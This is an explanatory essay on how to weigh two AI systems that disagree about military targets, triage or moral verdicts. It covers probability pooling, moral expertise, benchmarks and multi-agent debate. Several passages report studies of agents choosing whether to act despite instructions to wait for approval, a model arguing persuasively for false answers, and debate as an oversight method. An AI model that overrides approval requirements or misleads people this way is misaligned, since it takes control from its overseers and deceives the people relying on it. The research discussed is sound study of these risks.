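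The officer therefore needs more than two accuracy scores. The most useful record is the table above with real counts, which any test of both systems on the same vehicles can supply. Those counts reflect any correlation between the systems' errors, so nobody has to assume that the errors are independent. If military vehicles are rarer on the road than in the test, the officer has to adjust the result. For example, if one in ten vehicles on the road is military, the 41% becomes about 7%. The officer still has to decide separately whether a given probability justifies an attack.

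When two verdicts cancel out, even modest further evidence can determine what to believe. Suppose the officer, judging alone, is right about 70% of vehicles of either kind and makes errors independently of the systems. If two equally reliable systems disagree and the prior probability that the vehicle is military is 50%, the officer's judgment that it is civilian lowers that probability to 30%, the same as if nobody had consulted the systems. But 70% may be too high, because a vehicle that two good systems disagree about is probably harder than average for people to identify too.

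### Combining stated probabilities

Many systems can give a probability instead of just a verdict. Suppose A puts the probability that the vehicle is military at 0.9 and B puts it at 0.3. The equal weight view doesn't determine how to combine these numbers. Elga says the view doesn't always mean averaging, partly because an adviser may be a peer on one subject and not on another. Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?*, tried to state the view mathematically and found several of the most obvious formulations untenable.

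Three common rules give noticeably different answers:

| Rule | A says 0.9, B says 0.3 | Both say 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Normalized geometric averaging | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Multiplying the odds, from an even prior | 0.79 | 0.99 |

In Kelly's example of averaging, an agnostic who gives God's existence a probability of 0.5 and an atheist who gives it 0.1 both move to 0.3. Averaging makes most sense when one source is sound, the other is broken, and nobody knows which. If one source reports 0.9 and the other 0.3, each number has a 50% chance of being the one to use, so the combined probability is 0.60.

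A drawback of averaging is that the result depends on when it is done. Suppose a new report doubles the odds that the vehicle is military. If the officer averages first and then accounts for the report, the probability is 0.75. If both systems account for the report before the officer averages, it is 0.70. The information is the same in both cases, so the order shouldn't matter.

Normalized geometric averaging avoids this. The officer multiplies the two probabilities for "military" and takes the square root, which gives 0.520. The same calculation for "civilian", with 0.1 and 0.7, gives 0.265. Dividing 0.520 by the sum of the two results gives a combined probability of 0.66 for "military". This rule treats the two answers as readings of the same evidence, so two answers of 0.9 combine to 0.9. If the systems had separate evidence, the rule would be too cautious.

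Multiplying the sources' odds treats their evidence as separate. A's 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1 and B's 0.3 is odds of 3 to 7, which multiply to 27 to 7, a probability of about 0.79. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran et al., 2016) defends this rule as a simple way to learn from other people's probabilities. Under it, two people who are each fairly confident can make each other more confident, as they should if they have different evidence for the same conclusion. The rule is exactly right when the sources' evidence is independent given the truth, their probabilities are well calibrated (things they call 90% likely happen 90% of the time), and they started from an even prior.

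If the prior is not 50%, the officer must also divide by the prior odds, or the prior gets counted twice. Suppose only one vehicle in ten on this road is military, and both systems' estimates already account for this. B's 0.3 is then three times the usual rate, so it is evidence that the vehicle *is* military. Combining it with A's 0.9 gives 0.97, which is higher than either system's own figure. Two systems can therefore seem to disagree even when their evidence supports the same conclusion.

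The choice of rule should depend on what the systems have seen and how they were built. If A and B used drones on opposite sides of the vehicle, multiplying the odds may be close to correct. If they analyzed the same clip and were trained on similar data, multiplying would count much of the same evidence twice, so geometric averaging is probably closer.

Past cases can settle which rule to use better than intuition can. With an even prior, both rules multiply the two odds together and raise the product to a power w, which is ½ for geometric averaging and 1 for multiplying the odds. Testers can choose the w that best predicts the correct answers in past cases. If w were 0.7, the officer's estimate would be 0.72. Testers can also check the estimate directly by finding what fraction of vehicles were military when A gave about 0.9 and B gave about 0.3, though such wide gaps may be too rare for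 a reliable count. Both methods require cases with known correct answers, which are much easier to find for "this vehicle is military" than for "this attack is permissible".

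## Can AI systems be equally reliable about right and wrong?

Testers can check the verdict "this vehicle is military" by inspecting the vehicle. They can't check "this attack is permissible" in the same way, because people who know all the facts about an attack may still disagree about whether it was permissible. Madur could count how often models gave opposite moral verdicts, but the results couldn't show which model was right. Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, argue that we can't know whether a machine gives the right moral answers unless we already know them, and we don't know them for many questions.

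The philosopher Sarah McGrath makes a similar argument about people. She thinks nobody can identify the experts on controversial moral questions, and *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman, 2014) sets out her two reasons. The first is that there is no uncontroversial, independent way to check who is getting the answers right, whereas we can check a weather forecast by waiting to see whether it rains. The second is that long study of ethics hasn't led philosophers to agree.

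Fakhri (2021), in *How to Stand Your Ground in the Face of Moral Disagreement*, replies that requiring an independent check would rule out moral knowledge we have. Many people in the recent past thought slavery was permissible, and we have no such check to settle our disagreement with them. If moral knowledge required one, we wouldn't know that slavery is wrong. Fakhri thinks we have much better reason to believe that slavery is wrong than that we need the check. This argument is persuasive, and it means that some moral questions have usable answers. A system that approved of slavery would be mistaken. But the argument helps much less with the hard cases on which two good systems are likely to conflict, because few people are that certain of either answer.

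Sherman points out that we can sometimes tell who is more likely to be wrong even without identifying any experts. Abolitionists could reasonably think that the profits of the slave trade had distorted their opponents' judgment, and McGrath accepts this. They didn't need a list of correct moral answers, because financial interests are known to distort judgment on other subjects. A hospital can reason the same way about a triage system whose developer is owned by an insurer, if the system keeps sending expensive patients to the back of the queue. It is therefore easier to show that two systems are not moral peers than that they are.

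### Judging a peer without taking sides

On Elga's account, to decide whether somebody is your peer, you must set aside your own reasoning about the disputed question, and the other person's answer, and ask which of you would be more likely to be right if you disagreed. This is easy if you and a friend get different answers to 5,243,324 × 922, because you can judge her ability from her training and past results without assuming what the right answer is.

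It is much harder in Elga's main example, which concerns abortion. Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum. They disagree about whether abortion is permissible, and about whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how important rights are in ethics. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions. She therefore expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too, and doesn't count her as a peer.

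One objection is that Ann is assuming her own views on the related questions are correct, and perhaps she should set them all aside. Elga replies that too little of her outlook would then remain for her to have any definite opinion of Beth's moral judgment, so she would count Beth as neither a peer nor an inferior. Ann might still think that Beth is good at mathematics, but whether she thinks this makes Beth better at ethics depends partly on the moral views she has set aside.

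McGrath thinks Elga makes Ann and Beth seem further apart than they are. *Moral Intuitions, Reliability and Disagreement* (Killoren 2010) reports that McGrath expects them to agree on countless matters, including that slavery is abhorrent and that it is wrong to hurt people for amusement. This agreement gives Ann a reason to think Beth is about as likely as she is to get the hard questions right.

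The same dispute arises over two AI systems with different principles. Suppose that developers trained system A to minimize total deaths, and system B never to approve an attack that is expected to kill civilians. If an attack would probably kill two civilians and save ten other people, A would classify it as permissible and B as impermissible. The systems would also disagree about many related cases, and an officer who already accepts one of the principles would think that the system trained on it had the better record on them. If the officer sets all those cases aside, the remaining evidence is that both systems read the footage accurately and reason consistently. Kelly has defined peers by credentials like these, and A and B could meet that definition. But the credentials matter only if they make correct moral verdicts more likely, which the officer has no neutral way to check.

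McGrath would suggest testing both systems on uncontroversial cases. Systems A and B might follow different principles that give the same, uncontroversial answer in 900 of 1,000 cases and conflict in the other 100. Testers can score only the 900, and both systems get all of them right. If either principle is correct, the system that follows it is also right about the other 100, and the other system is wrong about all of them. Two systems with the same perfect score can therefore differ as much as possible in how reliable they are when they conflict.

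An officer who is undecided between the principles could still give each system a 50% chance of being right, which would make them peers in Elga's sense. But this 50% describes the officer's own uncertainty, not a record of past success. If two systems are equally good at recognizing vehicles, an officer who always follows A will be right in about half of their conflicts, whereas on these moral questions the officer will be right in all 100 conflicts or in none, assuming that one of the two principles is correct.

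### Substitutes for a correct answer

Researchers who want to score moral verdicts need a substitute for ground truth, and the most common one is majority opinion.

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 everyday dilemmas from Reddit and 51,776 judgments by commenters on whether the behavior was acceptable. They asked ten language models for as many verdicts on each dilemma as people had given, then compared the models' share of "acceptable" verdicts with the people's share. The best single models differed from people by 25 percentage points on average.

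The models came close to human opinion when nearly everybody agreed, but not when people were divided. On the most evenly split dilemmas, GPT models were off by about 34 points, so where people split roughly 50–50, these models split something like 84–16, usually in favor of "acceptable". The models also drew on fewer values. Their ten most common made up 81.6% of all the values in their explanations, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Newer models may do better, but these models' good results on easy moral questions were a poor guide to how they would handle contested ones.

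A test based on majority opinion measures how well a system predicts what most people think. If 55% of people call an act acceptable, the test marks a system wrong for siding with the other 45%, just as it would if 99% had disagreed with the system. The score also depends on whose opinions the test uses. In 2014, Sherman noted that Americans were leaning toward accepting homosexuality, but thought that most people in the world probably opposed same-sex marriage. The same systems would rank differently depending on which of those two populations supplied the answers.

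Another substitute is the judgment of professional ethicists. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests should assess moral reasoning as well as verdicts, including whether a system identifies the relevant features of a case, weighs them, and notices when information is missing. For MoReBench, a benchmark that takes a similar approach, philosophers wrote 10 to 30 criteria for a good analysis of each dilemma, and an automated judge checks how many a model's answer meets.

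Models got unimpressive scores on it, but Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think this was largely because of how the benchmark tested them. The philosophers had listed everything a good analysis should consider, while the models had written ordinary answers. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write lists of criteria too, the results were much better:

| Model | Score for ordinary answers | Score for lists of criteria |
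|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest score in one column and the lowest in the other, so which of these models are equally good at moral reasoning depends on the task. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, beats Gemini 2.5 Pro at writing lists, which suggests that the task rewards mentioning many considerations more than judging which of them matter. Two systems could mention every consideration on the philosophers' list, weigh them differently, and reach opposite verdicts.

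Zhu and Lazar also found that considerations raised only by the models outnumbered those raised only by the philosophers by more than two to one. But GPT-5.4 helped decide which considerations counted as missing, and its own lists came out furthest ahead. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) compares using language models as judges, when there are no correct answers to check against, to having students mark each other's homework. Using human experts as judges avoids that problem but not the one McGrath raised. The philosopher Cholbi argues that what qualifies someone as a moral expert depends on which moral theory one accepts.

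Of these substitutes, only a system's consistency with itself needs almost no outside answers. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested nine models as agents in three simulated jobs. In one, the agent detects a chemical leak and must decide whether to intervene at once, despite instructions to wait for approval. The researchers worded each scenario in five ways and raised the stakes in five steps, which for the leak ranged from a contained spill to the poisoning of a nature reserve and a nearby school. They ran each version 100 times.

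A coherent system may switch from waiting to intervening as the harm grows, but it shouldn't switch back, and the wording shouldn't matter. None of the nine models was coherent in all three jobs. In the worst case, rewording alone changed a model's intervention rate by 99 percentage points. Doing well in one job didn't predict doing well in another. A possible reason, described in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), is that language models can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints instead of one stable one.

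This kind of test can reveal that a system has no settled moral view, in which case there is little point in asking how reliable its view is. But the test can't show that two systems are equally likely to be right, because a system that always waits for approval and one that always intervenes would both score as perfectly consistent on the chemical leak.

### What kind of answer a moral question has

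Whether equal moral reliability makes sense depends on what moral claims are. Moral realists think there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. If they are right, A or B is wrong about the attack, and each system has a true rate of moral accuracy even if nobody can measure it.

Some realists might add that the contested cases are borderline ones. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* considers the idea that abortion is a borderline case of "permissible", a word with a sharp boundary that nobody can locate. A and B would then be peers on such questions only because both could only guess. The paper rejects this as a general defense of realism without moral experts, because torturing babies for fun is not a borderline case.

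According to relativists, a moral claim is true or false only relative to the standards of a person or a culture. If they are right, A and B could disagree and still both be perfectly reliable, each by its own standards. The officer would still have to decide which standards apply.

Other philosophers believe in faultless disagreement, in which one person affirms something, another denies it, and neither has made a mistake. The usual example is taste. If one diner calls a soup delicious and another disagrees, it would be odd to ask which has the better record of accuracy. If moral verdicts are like this, a conflict between A and B is not evidence that either has made a mistake. Critics reply that a claim and its denial can't both be true, so either one person is mistaken or the two aren't contradicting each other.

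Philosophers also disagree about whether the same evidence can support more than one reasonable verdict. Elga mentions the uniqueness thesis, according to which rational people can disagree only if they have different evidence. If this is true and both systems had the same information, at least one of them reasoned badly, and the mistake is worth looking for. If it is false, both systems may have reasoned well even though at most one is right, and an investigation might find no mistake.

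An officer or a doctor can act without settling these disputes. None of the views provides a way to score contested moral verdicts without first choosing a moral standard, so the practical problem is much the same under all of them.

### Taking moral advice from a machine

Even if some system were a moral expert, it isn't clear that people should accept its verdicts on trust. There is nothing odd about believing on a geographer's word alone that Tartu is in Estonia, but it seems much odder to believe on a moral expert's word alone that eating meat is permissible. McGrath thinks this is puzzling for moral realists, because if there are moral facts, some people should be better than others at discovering them.

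Her own explanation is that we want to understand why an action is right, and to do it for that reason. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers another. In the odd cases, the adviser knows no more of the relevant facts than you do and is no more clear-headed. Such an adviser is your peer, and you shouldn't completely replace your own judgment with a peer's.

Taking advice is not suspicious when the adviser has an advantage of this kind. In one of the paper's examples, John wants to give to the charity that saves the most lives per dollar, and a friend who works in the field tells him which one that is. She gives him only the facts he needs to pursue his own aim. In another, he asks a colleague what grade a disruptive student's essay deserves because he fears his annoyance will make him too harsh. AI systems can often help in both ways, since they may have more information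 than the user and no annoyance at the student.

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence*, propose software that takes moral principles from the user, gathers the facts and works out which option best fits those principles. A user who cares about animal welfare might ask it for a suitable restaurant. Its advice would take the form "if these are your principles, you should go to this restaurant." To stop people from using it for cruel purposes, Giubilini and Savulescu would have a group of moral experts set some basic limits, such as not advising anyone to kill or steal. This brings back the problem of identifying moral experts, but the problem is less severe here because people widely agree on such basic rules.

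The proposal defines moral reliability in a way testers can use. They can check whether the recommended restaurant serves meat, even though they can't establish whether everyone ought to avoid it. If two advisers work from the same clear principle and still disagree, at least one of them has the facts wrong or has misapplied the principle. If they work from different principles, they are answering different questions, so their disagreement doesn't show whether either is accurate.

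Volkman and Gabriels object that an adviser of this kind mostly makes people more consistent in the values they already have, and that pushing them toward better values would require moral knowledge that nobody has. They would prefer several AI "mentors", each trained in a different tradition, such as a virtual Epictetus and a virtual Confucius. The mentors would argue with one another and with the user, who would make the final decision. They would disagree by design, because Volkman and Gabriels think moral progress has always come from debate between different outlooks.

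They admit that this could make moral decisions harder, and even consider that the proper role of philosophy. Harder decisions may be fine for a hospital committee that has months to write a triage policy, but not for a doctor who has ten minutes to choose a patient. The mentors might at least keep people in practice at making moral judgments. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) discuss the risk that people who get moral advice from machines will lose the skill of judging for themselves, and favor advisers that inspire people to act morally over ones that merely tell them what to do.

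### Splitting a verdict into facts and values

When two systems give opposite moral verdicts, the person deciding can separate each system's factual estimates from the principle it used to reach its verdict. The systems' track records are relevant to the estimates, but the choice of principle is a choice of values.

Suppose a hospital has one free intensive care bed and two patients who need it, aged 70 and 30. System A recommends giving it to the older patient, and system B to the younger. The doctor asks each system for its estimates and the principle it applied:

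| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Older patient's chance of survival, with and without the bed | 80%, 20% | 70%, 20% |
| Younger patient's chance of survival, with and without the bed | 90%, 50% | 90%, 50% |
| Principle | Save the most lives | Save the most years of life |

Both systems also estimate that the older patient would live another 10 years after surviving, and the younger another 50.

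On A's estimates, the bed raises the older patient's chance of survival by 60 percentage points and the younger patient's by 40. On B's, the increases are 50 and 40 points. Saving the most lives therefore favors the older patient on both sets of estimates. The bed adds an expected 5 or 6 years of life for the older patient (50% or 60% of 10) and 20 for the younger (40% of 50), so saving the most years favors the younger patient on both. The systems' factual disagreement doesn't change which patient each principle favors. More accurate predictions of survival wouldn't resolve the conflict between the principles, because it is entirely about values.

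Now suppose B had put the older patient's chance of survival with the bed at only 55%, 35 points higher than without it. If the hospital wants to save the most years of life, the younger patient should still get the bed on either system's estimates. But if it wants to save the most lives, the bed should go to the older patient on A's estimates and to the younger on B's. The decision then depends on whether the older patient's chance of survival with the bed is above 60%, the point at which the bed would help both patients equally. The systems have track records on this question, so the hospital can look up similar past patients and see how many survived when A's estimate was about 80% and B's was about 55%.

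Choosing the principle first therefore makes sense, because the principle determines which factual disagreements matter. A system's accuracy should not influence that choice. If A predicts survival better than B, that is a reason to use A's estimates, but not a reason to prefer saving more lives over saving more years of life.

Some systems may be unable to state their principle, or may state one that doesn't match what they do. The doctor can then give both systems the same principle and ask again. If they now agree, the difference in principles was probably what divided them. If they still disagree, the doctor can give them the same estimates as well. If they disagree even then, at least one system has misapplied the principle, which in this case anybody can check with a calculator.

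Facts and values are sometimes hard to separate. As with sepsis, the systems may define "survival" differently (leaving the hospital alive, or being alive a year later), so the doctor has to check that their numbers measure the same thing. If the choice of definition changes who gets the bed, it is a choice of values too, and the doctor can't settle it by checking how accurate the systems are.

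## Can track records, stated reasons or a debate show which system is right?

A juror who hears two expert witnesses contradict each other usually can't tell from their own knowledge which one is right. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether a novice can have good reasons to trust one expert over the other. He considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. The philosopher Rico Hauswald calls the same problem with two AI systems the "subject/2-AI" problem, and Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, considers it nearly identical to the human one. Unlike the juror, an officer with two AI systems can make them argue with each other as many times as needed.

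### Credentials, interests and agreement from other systems

Goldman treats degrees and licenses as a form of agreement, because the authorities who award them confirm that a candidate has mastered what those authorities accept. The nearest equivalents for an AI system are benchmark scores and a regulator's approval. Two equally reliable systems will usually have similar scores and approvals, so these credentials rarely show which one is right.

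Interests can be more revealing. In research on new cancer drugs that Goldman cites, 38% of studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An AI system's supplier can also have a financial interest in its verdicts. If system A's supplier pays a penalty for every missed military vehicle and nothing for false alarms, it has a reason to tune A toward "military". The officer should then give less weight to A's "military" verdicts, but not to its "civilian" ones. If testers have already measured A's false alarms, their figures include this bias, and discounting A again would count it twice.

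A third system, C, could help break the tie, but its agreement with A is evidence for A only if C sides with A more often when A is right than when A is wrong. Goldman warns that extra opinions can be worthless, as when a guru's followers repeat whatever the guru believes. Suppose C has sided with A in 90% of the past conflicts where A was right and 60% of those where A was wrong. If A and B are otherwise equally likely to be right, C's support raises the probability that A is right from 50% to 60%. If both figures were 90%, the probability would stay at 50%.

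Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about dependent experts isn't true in general. One possible exception is a follower who chose the guru well. If a developer tested ten systems and trained C to imitate the best one, A, then C's agreement with A reflects A's general reliability. But the officer already knows about that reliability, so the agreement adds no evidence about this vehicle.

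### Track records on the right kind of case

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can often check a record even in a subject they don't understand, because many hard questions become easy later. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. In the same way, a patrol can walk up to a vehicle the two systems disagreed about and look inside.

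Equal overall scores can hide a large difference on the kind of case at hand, as they did with the X-ray tools on bedside films. Suppose testers try A and B on 1,000 vehicles, 100 of them partly hidden by trees:

| Vehicles | A correct | B correct |
|---|---|---|
| 900 in the open | 837 (93%) | 819 (91%) |
| 100 partly hidden | 63 (63%) | 81 (81%) |
| All 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 900 (90%) |

If the disputed vehicle is partly hidden, the officer should favor B, which is right in 71% of such conflicts. A is right in 57% of conflicts over vehicles in the open. These figures assume that the vehicle was equally likely to be military or civilian before the systems judged it, that the systems err independently, and that each errs equally often on both kinds of vehicle.

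The officer is least likely to have a good record for unusual cases. Only conflicts show which system is better, and A and B would conflict over about 42 of the 100 hidden vehicles. By the usual statistical standards, testers need about 40 conflicts to distinguish a system that is right in 71% of them from one that is right in half, so 42 is just enough. Ten hidden vehicles would have produced only about four conflicts, and B might have been right in three. Two equally good systems would produce a split at least that uneven five times in eight. If a type of vehicle makes up one in 1,000, a random sample would need about 95,000 vehicles to produce 40 conflicts over that type, so testers would do better to seek it out.

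An officer who searches the records after a conflict may also find patterns that are only luck. If two equally good systems have separate records in 20 categories, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant difference at the usual 5% level. Choosing the categories in advance is safer.

Records can mislead in other ways. If patrols inspect only the vehicles that were attacked, nobody learns how often the systems were wrong about the rest. A supplier can also replace the model behind a product overnight, and the record then describes software that is no longer in use.

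### What a stated reason is worth

Suppose A adds that the vehicle has a launch tube behind the cab, and B says the tube is a drainpipe. Goldman distinguishes two ways such arguments can help. In direct justification, the officer checks the claims and sees that they support the conclusion. In indirect justification, the officer can't check the claims, but infers from how well one side argues that it has more expertise. For instance, A might rebut every point B makes, while B can't rebut any of A's.

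*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* explains that Goldman and his successors chose to assess the experts rather than the issue because training gives experts such an advantage over novices. An officer is often better placed than a novice, since telling a launch tube from a drainpipe may take only a closer look at the footage. If the tube is there, it is evidence that the vehicle is military, even if A reached its verdict some other way and added the reason afterwards.

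Indirect justification depends on the link between reasons and verdict, and this link can be weak. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models that answered a question, read other models' responses, and then wrote out their reasoning before answering again. The researchers also forced an answer after the models had read the responses but before they had written anything. When a model changed its answer, the forced answer already matched the final one in 49–65% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 13–35% when models reconsidered alone. In many cases, then, the model had changed its answer before it wrote its reasoning. Larger models that reason at length may behave differently.

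These reasons often had little effect on the model that wrote them, but they influenced the models that read them. For one of the three models, seeing only another model's reasoning had about twice the effect of seeing only its answer.

People can be swayed by good presentation as well. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies may come from practice in debating rather than from knowledge, and language models reply quickly and smoothly whether or not they are right. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), a strong model argued to people for one of two answers, and in half of the prepared sessions it argued for the false one. People were right 51% of the time before hearing the argument and 49% afterwards. The experiment didn't isolate fluency, but it suggests that a single articulate adviser does little to help people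 tell true answers from false ones. The model's stated confidence wouldn't have helped much either, as the Lenz test showed.

### Letting the systems revise their answers

If one system's reasons are hard to judge, perhaps the other system can judge them. Du and co-authors (2024) developed an early version of a procedure now called multi-agent debate. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes the steps:

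1. Each model answers the question independently.
2. Each model reads all the answers from the previous round, usually with the reasons, and answers again.
3. The models repeat this for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The most common final answer becomes the group's answer.

With only A and B there is no majority, so the procedure settles a conflict only if one of them switches.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) summarizes two theories about whether debate should work. Choi and colleagues (2025) showed that when the models are alike, debate may leave the expected number of correct answers unchanged. For example, if either A or B is right and both are equally likely to give way, they will agree on the right answer half the time, no better than a coin toss. Hu and colleagues (2025) proved that debate can beat a simple vote under other conditions. Debate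 helps A and B only if the system that is wrong gives way more often than the one that is right.

In experiments, debate has had only a small advantage over voting. Batra and colleagues compared three rounds of debate among three copies of the same model with a majority vote on their first answers. Debate was 1.2 percentage points more accurate for two models and 0.5 points more accurate for a third, a gain that could be chance. But after debating, all three copies agreed on a wrong answer 3.1–7.4 points more often than when they reconsidered separately. Groups that began with a 2–1 split and ended up unanimous chose the initial majority's answer 73–83% of the time.

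Debate also removes the independence that makes agreement informative. Three models whose errors have a correlation of r are worth

3 ÷ (1 + 2r)

independent models. After twelve rounds on questions that had divided them, Batra and colleagues' debaters were worth 1.02–1.07 independent models, which implies a correlation of at least 0.9. Models that reconsidered alone were still worth 1.70–2.10.

Some models also defer to others too easily. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed four small models the answers of six simulated colleagues, without any reasons. Models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers when the colleagues were divided and 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer. Unanimous correct colleagues had a much smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%. This may be partly because the questions a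 model first gets wrong tend to be harder.

The models also varied widely in how often they abandoned correct answers. When six other agents gave wrong answers, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 96% of its correct ones and Gemma-2-9B only 18%. If A were like Qwen and B like Gemma, B would probably win most of their debates, whether or not it was right.

Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, in which people treat others' answers as evidence, from normative conformity, in which they go along with a group to fit in. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) reports that models show the normative kind too. According to Batra and colleagues, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) found that a single correct dissenter can make models much less likely to yield to a wrong majority. They traced the majority's influence to the middle layers of the network, where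 the models drew on their peers' messages.

However, AI systems can also change their answers without conforming to others. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) tested five copies of GPT-4o on questions that had divided them, and found that 37% of their answers were unstable even when each copy reconsidered alone. This is another reason to repeat a question before starting a debate about it.

Discussion seems to work better when the models differ. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss factual claims, after instructing some of them to hold false beliefs about the topic. When all seven were the same model, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they abandoned a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, so discussion corrected more errors than it introduced.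 *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) recommends also giving the models different information or tools, though it leaves testing this to future work. This is plausible, because if A's drone saw the vehicle's left side and B's drone saw the right, each system can tell the other something new.

### Debating moral dilemmas

When models debate a moral question, the outcome can depend more on how readily the models change their verdicts and on the rules of the debate than on the case. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) describes an experiment in which pairs of models assigned blame in 1,000 everyday conflicts from Reddit, chosen because human commenters disagreed about them. The models answered at the same time, read each other's verdicts and explanations, and could revise their own for up to four rounds.

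GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash initially disagreed on 464 of the conflicts and eventually settled 290 of them. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six debates, so at least 284 of the settlements adopted its original verdict. When the models instead answered in turn, so that one could see the other's verdict before giving its own, GPT-4.1 conformed readily and its verdicts depended heavily on which model went first. GPT-4.1 may have had the better arguments in the debates, but that wouldn't explain why it behaved so differently when the models took turns.

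Changing the rules of a debate can also turn deadlock into agreement. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) had models represent different stakeholders in ethical dilemmas. After three rounds of plain debate, only 6% of the groups fully agreed. In a later version, the models had to accept or reject a single proposal that included the changes each had demanded, and 95% of the groups agreed. Such a compromise may be valuable to people who have to live with the result, but its acceptance is not evidence that it is right. No compromise is possible when the only options are to fire or not to fire.

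### Debate before a judge

Irving and co-authors (2018) proposed a different kind of debate, to help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two systems defend opposite answers and criticize each other's arguments for a fixed number of turns. A person or a weaker AI model then reads the exchange and picks the winner. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

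In Carro and colleagues' version, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, with three turns each. Human judges were right 41% of the time before reading a debate and 58% afterwards. They started below 50% partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the topic. Unlike the single adviser, debate clearly improved on the judges' initial accuracy. But with about 100 people in each part of the experiment, 58% is not clearly better than a coin toss.

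Across the experiments in which people read debates, judges who were at least 75% confident afterwards were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. An officer who is still unsure after reading a debate should therefore take that doubt seriously.

AI judges produced mixed results. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 85% to 79%, a drop that chance could explain, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. One debater in each pair had to defend a statement it might have rejected, whereas A and B would each defend their own verdict. Real conflicts could be harder to judge, because both systems may have found plausible evidence for their answers.

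### Using a third model as arbiter

In a simpler procedure, a third model receives the case, both verdicts and the reasons for them, and chooses between the verdicts. Suppose A and B are each right 90% of the time with independent errors, so they conflict in 18% of cases. Tossing a coin in each conflict would keep overall accuracy at 90%. An arbiter that is right in 70% of the conflicts would raise it to 93.6%. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, the same arbiter would raise it only to 90.7%, because A and B would make most of their errors on the same cases, and those cases would not go to the arbiter.

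The arbiter's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will settle disagreements, because the vehicles that two good systems disagree about are probably harder than average to judge.

Arbiters may also favor answers that appear to be their own. Batra and colleagues gave a model its own previous response and another model's, then swapped the labels without changing the text. Labeling a response as the model's own roughly doubled the odds that one model would give the answer in that response, and nearly quadrupled them for another. Changing the response's position had almost no effect. The officer can hide the labels, but the arbiter may still prefer a familiar style, so it also makes sense to choose one unrelated to either system.

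Length and reputation can also sway a debate. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, by Ko, Shin and colleagues, studied models that made a final decision after hearing from others. The deciding models were less accurate when more of the others opposed the right answer, when those others were more capable, and when their arguments were longer. Limiting both sides to the same length is an easy precaution.

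Models seem to give track records more weight than titles. In an experiment by Batra and colleagues, describing the source of an argument as having a strong record rather than a poor one multiplied the odds that a model would adopt its answer by 1.8 to 6.7, depending on the model. Describing the source as a professor rather than a member of the public multiplied the odds by 1.0 to 2.2. The officer should therefore give an arbiter the systems' records on similar cases, and make sure they are accurate, because the models in this experiment had no other information about the source.

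### Making somebody responsible for the conflict

These methods help only if someone investigates. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents and teams had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no solution could do both.

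Software built by teams of agents running on Anthropic's Mythos Preview had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than software built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for two other models. A group chat helped partly, and only with some models. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Naming one agent as safety lead, with the authority to fix anything in the project, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

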